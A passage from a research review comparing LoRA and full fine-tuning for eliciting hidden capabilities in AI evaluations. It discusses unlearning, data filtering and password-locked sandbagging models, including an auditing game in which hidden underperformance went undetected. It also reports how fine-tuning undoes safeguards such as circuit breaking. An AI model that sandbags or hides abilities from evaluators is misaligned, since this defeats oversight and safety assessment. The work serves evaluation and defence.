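The same experiment is evidence that intruder dimensions make little difference to the ability being trained. The RoBERTa models reached equivalent accuracy with either method, and the number of intruder dimensions did not correlate with test accuracy to a statistically significant degree. The differences the paper documents are in the weights and in side effects, although its title calls the equivalence of the two methods an illusion.

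Those side effects could still mislead an evaluator. For example, fine-tuning on chemistry questions might weaken a model's coding, so the model would score too low on a test that needs both. LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues instruction-tuned models on code, then tested them on common sense and school science. The fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4%, compared with 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64. But LoRA can also forget a lot. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA substantially lowered performance on the model's earlier tasks, and a penalty for moving away from the original model recovered about 4 percentage points. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates.

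Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, and its performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. They merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next, so the intruder dimensions accumulated. An evaluator can avoid this accumulation by training every adapter from the original model.

### Penalties that a higher rank does not fix

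Thinking Machines Lab concedes two problems with LoRA, one of which is that it loses more than full fine-tuning does from a large batch size, the number of examples averaged over before each change to the weights. When the lab trained on 10,000 examples of worked reasoning, larger batches raised LoRA's final loss more than that of full fine-tuning, by an amount that did not depend on the rank. With batches of 32 examples, the gap was smaller and shrank as training continued. Both methods did best with small batches, so an evaluator who can choose the batch size can avoid most of the problem.

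The lab suspects that the cause is LoRA's use of a product of two matrices. Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2025), in *LoFT*, work out what this product does to a training step. Let G be the gradient for the full matrix W and η the learning rate. In the simplest kind of training, full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG. LoRA changes B and A at the same time, and (leaving out the factor α/r) their product BA changes by

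−η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG) + η²GAᵀBᵀG

The current values of A and B therefore determine which parts of the gradient reach the weights and how they are rescaled. The last term has no counterpart in full fine-tuning, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. This might help explain the penalty for large batches, which generally need a higher learning rate. Lee and colleagues found that larger batches needed higher rates in their sweeps, and also that LoRA's best score fell when the batch was too large, even at a well-chosen rate.

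Where the adapters go also matters. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, rank-128 adapters on the MLP matrices learned clearly better than rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices, despite having slightly fewer weights (about 240 million versus 250 million). Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones brought no further improvement. The lab found the same ordering on a second model with a different architecture and in reinforcement learning, and Biderman and colleagues found it on code at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

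Because of this penalty, a poor score among the many older results from attention-only adapters is weak evidence of what LoRA could do with the MLP layers included. An evaluator who can adapt only the attention layers also can't make up for the penalty by raising the rank.

### Attempts to close the gap

LoFT is designed to make each LoRA step as close as possible to a full fine-tuning step. It updates only one of the two thin matrices at a time, which removes the η² term. It also rescales the gradient so that the change to W is as close to −ηG as the other matrix allows.

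The remaining problem is the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. In LoRA, these averages come from steps when A and B had other values, so they contain different parts of the gradient. LoFT converts the averages to the current directions at every step. When the rank equals the full size of the matrix, LoFT is identical to full fine-tuning with AdamW, the usual optimizer. In a toy problem whose correct answer was a random matrix of rank 8, LoFT at rank 8 nearly matched full fine-tuning, and removing any of its main components made it much slower. LoFT used up to 26% more memory than plain LoRA.

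On eight tests of common-sense reasoning, Tastan and colleagues report an average of 80.5% for LoFT on Llama-2-7B and 68.7% for plain LoRA, both at rank 16. On the newer LLaMA3-8B, the scores were much closer, at 85.6% and 85.0%. The large gain on Llama-2-7B is more likely due to plain LoRA settings that suited the model badly than to LoFT itself, because plain LoRA scored 73.6% on LLaMA-7B, that model's weaker predecessor.

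LoFT is also one of the nine variants that scored about the same as plain LoRA after Lee and colleagues tuned them all. Another, PiSSA, starts the adapter from the largest parts of the original matrix instead of from zero, and its inventors reported an improvement of around 10% on GSM8K. Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA works best at about a tenth of plain LoRA's learning rate, so a comparison at one shared rate can favour either method. Changes like these can make training less sensitive or bring it closer to full fine-tuning in theory, but there is little evidence so far that they raise the best score an adapter can reach.

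### What an average hides

Tang and colleagues compared the two methods more broadly in 2026, with three small models and three tasks. Besides database queries, they trained the models on multiple-choice medical questions and on a set of false facts, which the models could not have known already. They searched over learning rates and schedules for both methods and tried LoRA at five ranks from 8 to 128. The table shows how many points the best adapter scored above or below full fine-tuning:

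| Task | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | −4.73 | −4.17 | −5.69 |
| Medical questions | +4.04 | +2.27 | +2.30 |
| Database queries | −0.83 | −0.42 | +0.17 |

Over all nine settings, the best adapter trailed full fine-tuning by an average of only 0.8 points, but that average combines larger gaps in opposite directions. An evaluator using LoRA would have underestimated the models' ability to learn false facts by 4 to 6 points, while one using full fine-tuning would have underestimated their medical ability by 2 to 4 points. Tang and colleagues suggest that the low rank may have protected the models from overfitting on the medical questions, but they did not test this.

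Most of these scores come from single runs, and picking the best of five ranks slightly inflates LoRA's results. The scores on false facts also varied unevenly with rank. Qwen2.5-3B got 70.6% at rank 8, 61.3% at rank 32 and 70.9% at rank 128, which one would not expect if the adapters simply lacked capacity. Still, full fine-tuning beat LoRA at every rank on all three models.

Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, came across a similar pattern while studying how training on one task affects others. They fine-tuned a model on one benchmark in one language and recorded how its scores changed across four benchmarks in eleven languages. To check that their results did not depend on LoRA, they repeated part of the study with full fine-tuning on three models, two training benchmarks and three training languages. The average change in score differed by only 0.04 percentage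 points between the methods, and the median difference was zero. Individual changes had a correlation of 0.83 across methods. But scores moved in the same direction under both methods in only about 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

That figure probably exaggerates the disagreement. Scores rose by less than a point on average, and each test had 400 questions, so one changed answer moved the score by a quarter of a point. Many of the changes must have been so small that chance could have reversed their direction. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also used the same learning rate for both methods, and a separate sweep for each might have narrowed or widened the gap between the results.

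Even so, the comparison shows why an average is the wrong measure of a single ability. Suppose an adapter scores 5 points too high on half of all abilities and 5 points too low on the other half. Its average error is zero, but every individual score is off by 5 points. An evaluator who tests only for help with cyberattacks could underestimate that ability, and an overestimate of the model's French grammar would not offset the error. The evaluator needs to know how much the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning varies from task to task, and most comparisons report too few tasks to show this.

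### Which gaps survive a fair learning rate

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* gives the best support for the reply that many of the reported gaps come from badly chosen learning rates. It is the October 2026 comparison on detecting unsafe prompts, which used models with 400 million weights. It fixed its learning rates and analysis in advance and trained most versions 15 times with different random seeds. At those rates, full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points on the encoder, a model that reads the whole prompt and outputs a label, and by about 2.7 points on the decoder, which works from left to right like an ordinary chat model.

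The authors then ran the same learning-rate search for both methods on the encoder and repeated the test. LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, well within the 2-point margin they had set in advance for equivalence. They did not run a search for the decoder, but its gap closed when they trained it to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict. LoRA gained 4.0 points and full fine-tuning about 1.3, and both finished at roughly 82.6%. A sentence of the same length that gave no reason did not help, so the content of the reasons mattered. LoRA had apparently made poorer use of the data when trained on labels alone, and the richer demonstrations made up for it.

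At the original learning rates, the encoder's gap was 5.8 points on adversarial prompts unlike those in its training data, nearly three times the gap on familiar ones. The repeated test used familiar prompts, so it does not show whether a better learning rate also closes the gap on unfamiliar ones.

The learning rate can't explain every shortfall, though. Biderman and colleagues tuned it for each method, and their adapters still did worse than full fine-tuning in continued pretraining at every rank, and when trained on code instructions at ranks 16 and 64. Tang and colleagues also searched over learning rates and still found the gap on false facts in all three models. Thinking Machines Lab swept the learning rate too, so a poor choice of rate is unlikely to explain why adapters did worse with large batches or when applied only to attention layers.

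*LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) also found a gap when testing very high ranks on small image models. Giving each method its own learning rate narrowed LoRA's deficit but did not close it. On one model, DeiT-Tiny, full fine-tuning of the same matrices beat LoRA in all three seeds, both when the rank equaled the model's width and when it was three times the width. At four times the width, three seeds were too few to tell the methods apart. Language models may behave differently from these tiny image models. But an adapter has enough capacity at such ranks, so its deficit must come from how it trains.

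## The view that it depends on whether the ability is already there

In the results so far, adapters generally kept up with full fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and conversations, but fell behind when researchers trained models on billions of tokens of raw code, or on false facts that the models could not have known. According to the third position, this is because uncovering an existing ability takes only a small change to the model, while teaching a new one may take more capacity than a small adapter has. If this is right, an evaluator limited to adapters can find a model's hidden abilities but may underestimate what someone could teach it.

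### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Some support for this view comes from research on what ordinary fine-tuning does inside a model. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial tasks, so they knew which abilities each model had. In one experiment, the model learned during pretraining to count how often a letter, almost always *a*, occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always had one more *b* than *a*. The model could get the right answer by counting *a*, as before, and adding one.

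The fine-tuned model did well on strings with this pattern and badly on others. Jain and colleagues call what it had learned a wrapper, a small change on top of an ability that is still there. When they fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting only 5 to 15 neurons (single units in the network) made the model count *a* well again, but also made it worse at its new task.

An adapter should be able to make a change this small. Altering the incoming weights of 15 neurons alters 15 rows of a weight matrix, so the change has a rank of at most 15. However, Jain and colleagues did not train adapters. They showed that the wrapper depended on those few neurons, but the rest of the network may also have changed, and a higher learning rate could change more of the model's computation.

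They also tested whether fine-tuning can delete an ability. They pretrained models on simple stories, some with a plot twist, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they trained a model whose pretraining stories had no twists. Two of the fine-tuned models started this last stage at the same level as the control, with twists in 12% of their stories:

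| Training steps | Two models that had stopped writing twists | Model pretrained without twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12%, 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56%, 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69%, 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75%, 81% | 81% |

The models that had seen twists in pretraining recovered faster, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. An evaluator looking only at the final scores could not have told which model had the ability all along. The samples were probably small, since nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth.

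### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues made a broader claim about the models people use. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that training it as an assistant mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. They used 1,000, with varied questions and answers in a consistent style. *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on using AI to summarise research, describes a study in which people rated the resulting model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. But style affects such ratings, so they are weak evidence about difficult abilities.

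*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested the hypothesis by changing only an untuned model's output layer. This made the model about as safe and inoffensive as its aligned version, but it still did worse on mathematics and on questions that test truthfulness. The paper concludes that alignment involves more than superficial knowledge.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that superficial knowledge need not be confined to the last layer. They restate the hypothesis in terms of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score δ on a task T when it can use the model's weights θ:

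C(T at δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ using θ

The program may contain a prompt, a set of training examples or the weights of an adapter. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the length of any program that works is an upper bound on it. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did not do substantially better.

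The shortest useful programs contained prompts, those of medium length contained training examples, and the longest contained adapters. An adapter's weights can take far more bits to write down than the examples that produced them, so the size of an adapter overstates how much it has learned.

One model, SmolLM3, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of all its 3 billion weights at two bytes each, so the best score probably came from full fine-tuning. However, the training data was only about 4 megabytes, so the model cannot have learned gigabytes of information from it. The result suggests that full fine-tuning had some advantage here, but not that the task needed gigabytes of new information.

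Later training can also make an ability easier to elicit. The pretrained version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. For the finished version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. This may be partly because the developers included GSM8K's training problems in the later training.

### Counting the bits a model learns

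Donoway and colleagues measure what a model learns directly, using a quantity they call excess description length, or EDL. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss on the correct answer, measured in bits. They subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples and add up the differences:

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before training on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the first four losses are 5, 3, 1 and 1 bits and L is 1 bit, the EDL is 6 bits. If the answers are random, the model can memorise them but does no better on new examples, so the EDL is about zero.

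Eliciting an ability can take very few bits, because an example may only need to show which of the model's abilities to use. A correct reply to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example can settle which kind of reply is wanted. *Bits That Count* reports that a single example often unlocks a large fraction of a model's best performance when the ability is already there. Teaching a missing ability to a similar level takes orders of magnitude more information. As the dataset grows, the EDL per example falls steadily in elicitation but can rise at first in teaching, perhaps because the model has to learn several parts of a skill before it can use any of them.

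*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained weights instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Even rank-1 adapters on large models have far more weights than that. Still, an evaluator looking for a model's highest score may care about the remaining 5%.

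Donoway and colleagues also report that adapters start to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained weight in elicitation, and at about 1 bit or more in teaching. By these figures, a rank-16 adapter with 44 million weights would start to fall behind at between 440,000 and 4.4 million bits in elicitation, and at about 44 million or more in teaching. So an adapter can absorb less before falling behind when it is eliciting an ability than when it is teaching one. The third position still holds if elicitation needs few enough bits to stay below this lower limit, but a very small adapter could miss part of a latent ability. Donoway and colleagues do not yet have a theory that explains these limits.

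Their best evidence comes from an experiment that controlled whether the model already had the skill. They first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, and then measured how it learned a task that depended on that skill. Teaching the skill first made the later task look like elicitation instead of teaching and lowered the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100. The results cover only supervised fine-tuning, and EDL depends on the training method as well as the model and data.

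### Telling hidden knowledge from absent knowledge

An evaluator usually has to infer what a model learned in pretraining from how it responds to fine-tuning. One sign of a hidden ability is that a few examples restore it. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of a deliberately hidden coding ability with a few demonstrations. But it is hard to say how many examples are too many, and a better score may only mean that the model has learned the format. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* reports an extreme case, in which training an adapter on thousands of random sequences improved the model's predictions even on random sequences it had never seen, although by the study's measure the adapter had memorised none of its training data.

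Recovery after training on unrelated examples is better evidence that the ability was already there. If a model starts answering chemistry questions correctly after training on text that contains no chemistry, the text cannot have taught it the answers. An evaluator can also train the model on some of the facts it may be withholding and test it on others. If nobody could work out the second set from the first, any improvement on the second must come from knowledge the model already had.

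Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this last test to study unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. Under their strict definition of removal, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the model's weights should contain no clue as to whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

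For each dataset, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. They chose the split so that knowing the 628 would be little help with the 157. One dataset contained the years of major 20th-century events. The facts were in plain text for unlearning and in multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. They tried three unlearning methods at strengths that lowered the model's accuracy on other knowledge by at most 5%, and most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

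They compared the unlearned model with the original after giving both the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of the knowledge was evidently still in the weights. But guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 42% if the original model got 60% of four-choice questions right.

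Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years to check that retraining was not teaching the missing answers. A model that had never seen these facts reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned a model on the birth years and used three unlearning methods to remove them. With two of the methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35%, so the test does not always find hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had stored these facts more superficially than pretraining would, which made them easier to remove.

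They also built a model that they knew would retain facts after unlearning. They taught it random birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and applied unlearning to the second. The frozen layers still contained the knowledge, but accuracy fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining on other birth years brought it back up to 83%.

A low recovery rate still does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because each fact might be hidden in a different place in the model, so that recovering some would not help recover the rest. The test is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent pieces. Deeb and Roger asked whether the knowledge was still there, and their main experiments do not compare adapters with full fine-tuning.

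### Keeping knowledge out of pretraining

Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main pretraining stage. They tested the models on harmless biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

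Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Three other language models could all answer 32% of the questions from the answer choices alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and two filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a version where the models did not see the choices side by side, the filtered models scored about as well as chance.

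O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of relevant text, but the models learned little and their scores stayed low. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not improve their biology scores either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics. These results fit the view that circuit breaking hides knowledge the model still has, while filtering prevents the model from learning it.

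The third position predicts that full fine-tuning will do better than adapters on these filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues ran two attacks with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA, but their main plots show only the mean and standard deviation of all four, so the plots do not show which method recovered more. They do limit how large the difference could be, because the average of the two LoRA runs can differ from the average of the two full fine-tuning runs by at most twice the standard deviation. *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that absent knowledge is harder to bring out than hidden knowledge, but not that the difficulty is greater for adapters.

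### Is the distinction useful?

The line between uncovering and teaching is not sharp. A model may know the chemistry a task requires but not the laboratory procedure, so the same fine-tuning uncovers one part of the ability and teaches the other. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled program length at which an adaptation stops being superficial, so they report the whole trade-off between program length and score.

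Experiments on filtering also find differences of degree. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured how much medical text models needed to relearn what filtering or unlearning had suppressed. The loss of an unlearned model fell steeply almost at once, while filtered models improved more gradually. Models with 1.8 billion weights needed 13 times as many tokens to relearn if individual medical tokens had been removed from pretraining as they did after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many if whole documents had been removed. Knowledge that developers had tried to keep out of a model therefore sometimes took almost as little training to restore as knowledge they had tried to remove afterwards. The success of *DETER* (2026), which suppresses knowledge during pretraining, is also measured by how much fine-tuning a model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one.

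A more serious problem is that the position can become circular. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests that the number of weights a task needs could help to distinguish elicitation from teaching. But if "latent" means that training a few weights is enough, then adapters can recover every latent ability by definition. In the sonar experiment described earlier, a rank-4 adapter came close to full fine-tuning on images unlike the ordinary pictures in the model's pretraining data. One could call this a counterexample because the model learned something new, or argue that the model could already recognise shapes and edges, so the adapter only uncovered an ability. If an ability is labelled latent or new according to how well the adapter did, no result can count against the position.

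To avoid this, researchers need to establish whether the ability is there before they compare the two methods. Donoway and colleagues did so by teaching the skill first, so their experiment is stronger evidence than the correlations. Another way is to use filtered models, which O'Brien and colleagues have released. Others could give filtered and unlearned models the same training, using both adapters and full fine-tuning, with a separate learning-rate sweep for each method and enough runs to compare the two. If this view is right, the gap between the methods should be larger on the filtered models.

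For someone planning misuse, the total cost of fine-tuning matters, not whether it uncovers an ability or teaches it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, and anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Good training data may be a bigger obstacle. The study's biology data and tests came from a larger collection that also covers cybersecurity and cost more than $200,000 in total to create. Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and no safeguard in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. An evaluator estimating what a determined person could do with the weights therefore has to consider abilities that the person could teach the model. If the third position is right, an adapter is more likely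 to miss these abilities than ones the model already has.

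## Recovering abilities that a model hides

To test whether adapters elicit as much capability as full fine-tuning, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. If fine-tuning raises an ordinary model's score on chemistry questions from 40% to 60%, its true best might be 60% or 90%, so researchers can't tell how much the training missed. They therefore build models that hide an ability on purpose. The most common kind is the password-locked model, which does a task well if the prompt contains a certain phrase and badly otherwise. The score with the password is then the target for any method that has to work without it.

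Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, grade a method by the share of the gap it closes:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 30% when locked, 80% with the password and 70% after fine-tuning, the recovery is 80%.

### Unlocking with a few demonstrations

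Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models to find out when fine-tuning is enough to reveal an ability. In their coding experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer like a version of itself that they had fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions, but only when the prompt began and ended with a password. Otherwise, they trained it to answer like Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. Most of the prompts without the password contained a wrong one, such as a sentence about swordfish, so the model had to learn the exact phrase.

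They locked other models in the same way on competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. They used different problems for locking, unlocking and testing, so a model could not pass the test by remembering answers.

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The model was trained on each demonstration many times, up to about a thousand when there was only one. Recovering the ability on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because an MMLU answer is a single letter, which gives the model less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise.

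Unlocking also spread to other skills. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics unlocked the other branches as effectively as a mixture of demonstrations from all of them. When a model was locked on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one also raised its score on the other. On MMLU, how much unlocking spread depended on the subject. Even when each subject had its own password, unlocking one usually unlocked the rest, although those models were less well locked to begin with.

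The method fell short on explaining mistakes in code. The researchers had used reinforcement learning to make the password-unlocked behaviour better than their reference answers, so a model that imitated those answers could not match it. When they used the stronger model's explanations as demonstrations, the gap nearly closed.

On two of the four tasks, training on a few of the weak model's poor answers unexpectedly made the locked model slightly better. The model could not have learned to do better from those answers, so the training must have disturbed the lock. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that some locks are fragile.

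All of these experiments used full fine-tuning, with an optimizer that uses so little memory that every weight can be trained on one processor. They show that very little data can undo a lock, but they did not test whether an adapter would need more.

### Harder locks and a blind test

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their password locks. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues protected theirs by adding circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal activations, as well as its answers, to change when the password is missing.

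*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises results from Hofstätter and colleagues. Either prompting or fine-tuning recovered hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code. Steering vectors failed. The summary describes the successful method only as fine-tuning, which could mean adapters or full updates.

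In these studies, the researchers who tried to unlock a model knew that it was locked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, describes a game in which one team prepared five models and another team, which didn't know which of them were sandbagging, had to find out.

Two of the five models hid abilities. Cedar, built from a Llama model with 70 billion weights, imitated the 8-billion-weight Llama on a wide range of tasks. Oak, built from the same large model, underperformed only on hacking challenges. Its password was the indentation of the list of available tools, and it did well with two spaces and badly with the usual four. The other three models hid nothing, but two of them had distracting habits, such as switching languages in the middle of an argument. The third was the 8-billion-weight Llama, padded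 with layers that did nothing to make it look bigger.

In the first phase, the investigators could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but they could not train the models. After 160 person-hours they had classified one model of the five correctly, and they recommended Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. In the second phase they had 80 person-hours and could fine-tune. They trained each model on one correct transcript from Claude Opus 4, repeated up to 64 times, and kept whichever version scored best on the test. This exposed Cedar and brought the number of correct classifications to two. They ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges, but after the game the researchers found that it would have worked on Oak too:

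| Model and test | Without password | With password | After one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar, programming | 44% | 48% | 53% |
| Cedar, hacking challenges | 31% | 58% | 59% |
| Cedar, science questions | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% |
| Oak, hacking challenges | 28% | 41% | 64% |

Every score after training is higher than the score with the password, so the password score was not the models' maximum. Some of the excess is new learning, because the tic-tac-toe opponent always answered the same moves the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration. Some of it may be ability that the models had never shown. The original 70-billion-weight Llama, which was never locked, also rose from 57% to 63% on the hacking challenges after the same training.

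Honest models also improved, one of them by 10 points on the science questions, so a large gain does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do, because the higher score is the useful one either way.

Taylor and colleagues found much less transfer between skills than Greenblatt and colleagues had, at least for Oak, the model that hid only one skill. Training Oak on a reasoning question improved its reasoning by 7 points but did not improve its hacking. In contrast, training Cedar on a single science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points. An evaluator who has demonstrations only for harmless tasks could miss an ability that a model hides as selectively as Oak did.

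Taylor and colleagues report the number of passes, the learning rates and the hardware for this training, but not whether they trained adapters or all the weights. The three best-known studies of locked models therefore provide strong evidence that fine-tuning can recover hidden abilities, but almost none on whether adapters recover as much as full fine-tuning.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same hidden abilities

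Niyigaba and colleagues directly compared parameter-efficient and full fine-tuning. They used prompts that told models to underperform, then trained each model on four correct answers to MMLU questions. They chose the settings for every method on a separate set of MMLU questions. They tested the models on MMLU, WMDP (multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks) and ARC (school science questions). The table shows the mean accuracy over five trials, in percent, with the standard deviation between trials. The last column is for a much smaller intervention, on selected attention heads.

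| Model and test | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, MMLU | 64.9 ± 5.2 | 68.1 ± 9.4 | 71.4 ± 2.8 |
| Mistral-24B, WMDP | 54.1 ± 4.2 | 58.6 ± 7.5 | 60.7 ± 0.8 |
| Mistral-24B, ARC | 85.9 ± 2.8 | 86.1 ± 9.9 | 89.9 ± 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 57.1 ± 10.9 | 63.6 ± 19.3 | 70.3 ± 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, WMDP | 48.3 ± 8.4 | 54.8 ± 14.5 | 63.6 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, ARC | 74.4 ± 18.5 | 77.0 ± 32.4 | 89.1 ± 3.2 |
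| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU | 60.1 ± 6.4 | 62.4 ± 7.4 | 63.7 ± 4.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, WMDP | 54.1 ± 3.1 | 57.3 ± 2.4 | 57.5 ± 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ARC | 78.9 ± 8.3 | 75.7 ± 11.3 | 81.1 ± 5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 74.5 ± 11.6 | not run | 76.8 ± 1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, WMDP | 57.9 ± 13.2 | not run | 62.9 ± 2.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ARC | 80.4 ± 24.6 | not run | 87.4 ± 3.8 |

Full fine-tuning had the higher mean in eight of the nine comparisons and led by 2.9 points on average across all nine. However, the trials varied so much that no gap reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The nine results are also not independent. All the demonstrations came from MMLU, so the three tests of each model were probably run on the same fine-tuned copies.

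One failed training run in five may explain the large spreads for Qwen3-32B. On ARC, four runs at about 91% and one at about 19% would produce the mean of 77.0% and the standard deviation of 32.4. The model scored 17.8% before any training, so the fifth run would have left it locked. Four successful runs and one failure would also fit the full fine-tuning results on MMLU and WMDP. This is a guess, because Niyigaba and colleagues give only means and spreads. If it is right, the averages mostly reflect how often training failed, and an evaluator could fix that by repeating the run and keeping the best model.

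More demonstrations also made training more reliable. With 16 instead of four, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B reached 73.8% on MMLU, and the standard deviation fell from 19.3 to 2.0. The researchers did not test LoRA with 16 demonstrations, so they cannot say whether its deficit would have shrunk too.

They then tested models with hiding trained into the weights, using four that Hofstätter and colleagues had built from Mistral models. Two had only a password lock, and the other two also had circuit breaking. "Base" is the model after pretraining only, and "instruct" is the version tuned to follow instructions. The last column is for prefilling, which needs no training. The evaluator starts the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer, and the model continues the reply.

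| Locked model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Selected heads | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password, base | 39.2 ± 11.9 | 28.2 ± 17.1 | 52.3 ± 1.0 | 57.0 |
| Password, instruct | 21.5 ± 11.0 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 51.6 ± 1.7 | 50.3 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 55.2 ± 5.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 | 57.1 ± 3.2 | 60.8 |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 34.0 ± 10.6 | 29.4 ± 10.7 | 39.2 ± 5.8 | 25.4 |

Here LoRA beat full fine-tuning on three of the four models, but again by margins that chance could explain. Both kinds of fine-tuning did badly on the plain password locks, where prefilling did far better. Prompting also beat training on Qwen3-32B, one of the models that had only been told to underperform. With five correct examples in its prompt, it scored 73.0% on MMLU. An evaluator who fine-tuned these models without also trying a few prompts would have underestimated them, whichever fine-tuning method they used.

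These results rule out a large, consistent advantage for full fine-tuning in this setting, but five trials on four demonstrations are too noisy to rule out a gap of several points. Niyigaba and colleagues do not give the rank of their adapters, so it is unclear whether a higher rank would have helped.

### Where to intervene

The intervention on attention heads trains orders of magnitude fewer weights than LoRA, yet it had the highest mean of the three trained methods in all but one case. To choose the heads, Niyigaba and colleagues recorded every head's output on 400 questions, once with the model answering honestly and once with it sandbagging. They grouped heads whose outputs varied together, and picked those that lost the most connections to their own group during sandbagging. They then replaced the output z of each selected head with

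z′ = gz + u(vᵀz)

Here g is a number, and u and v are lists as long as z. Training starts with g and u at zero, which switches the head off, and then adjusts all three. A head with 128 outputs needs only 257 trained weights.

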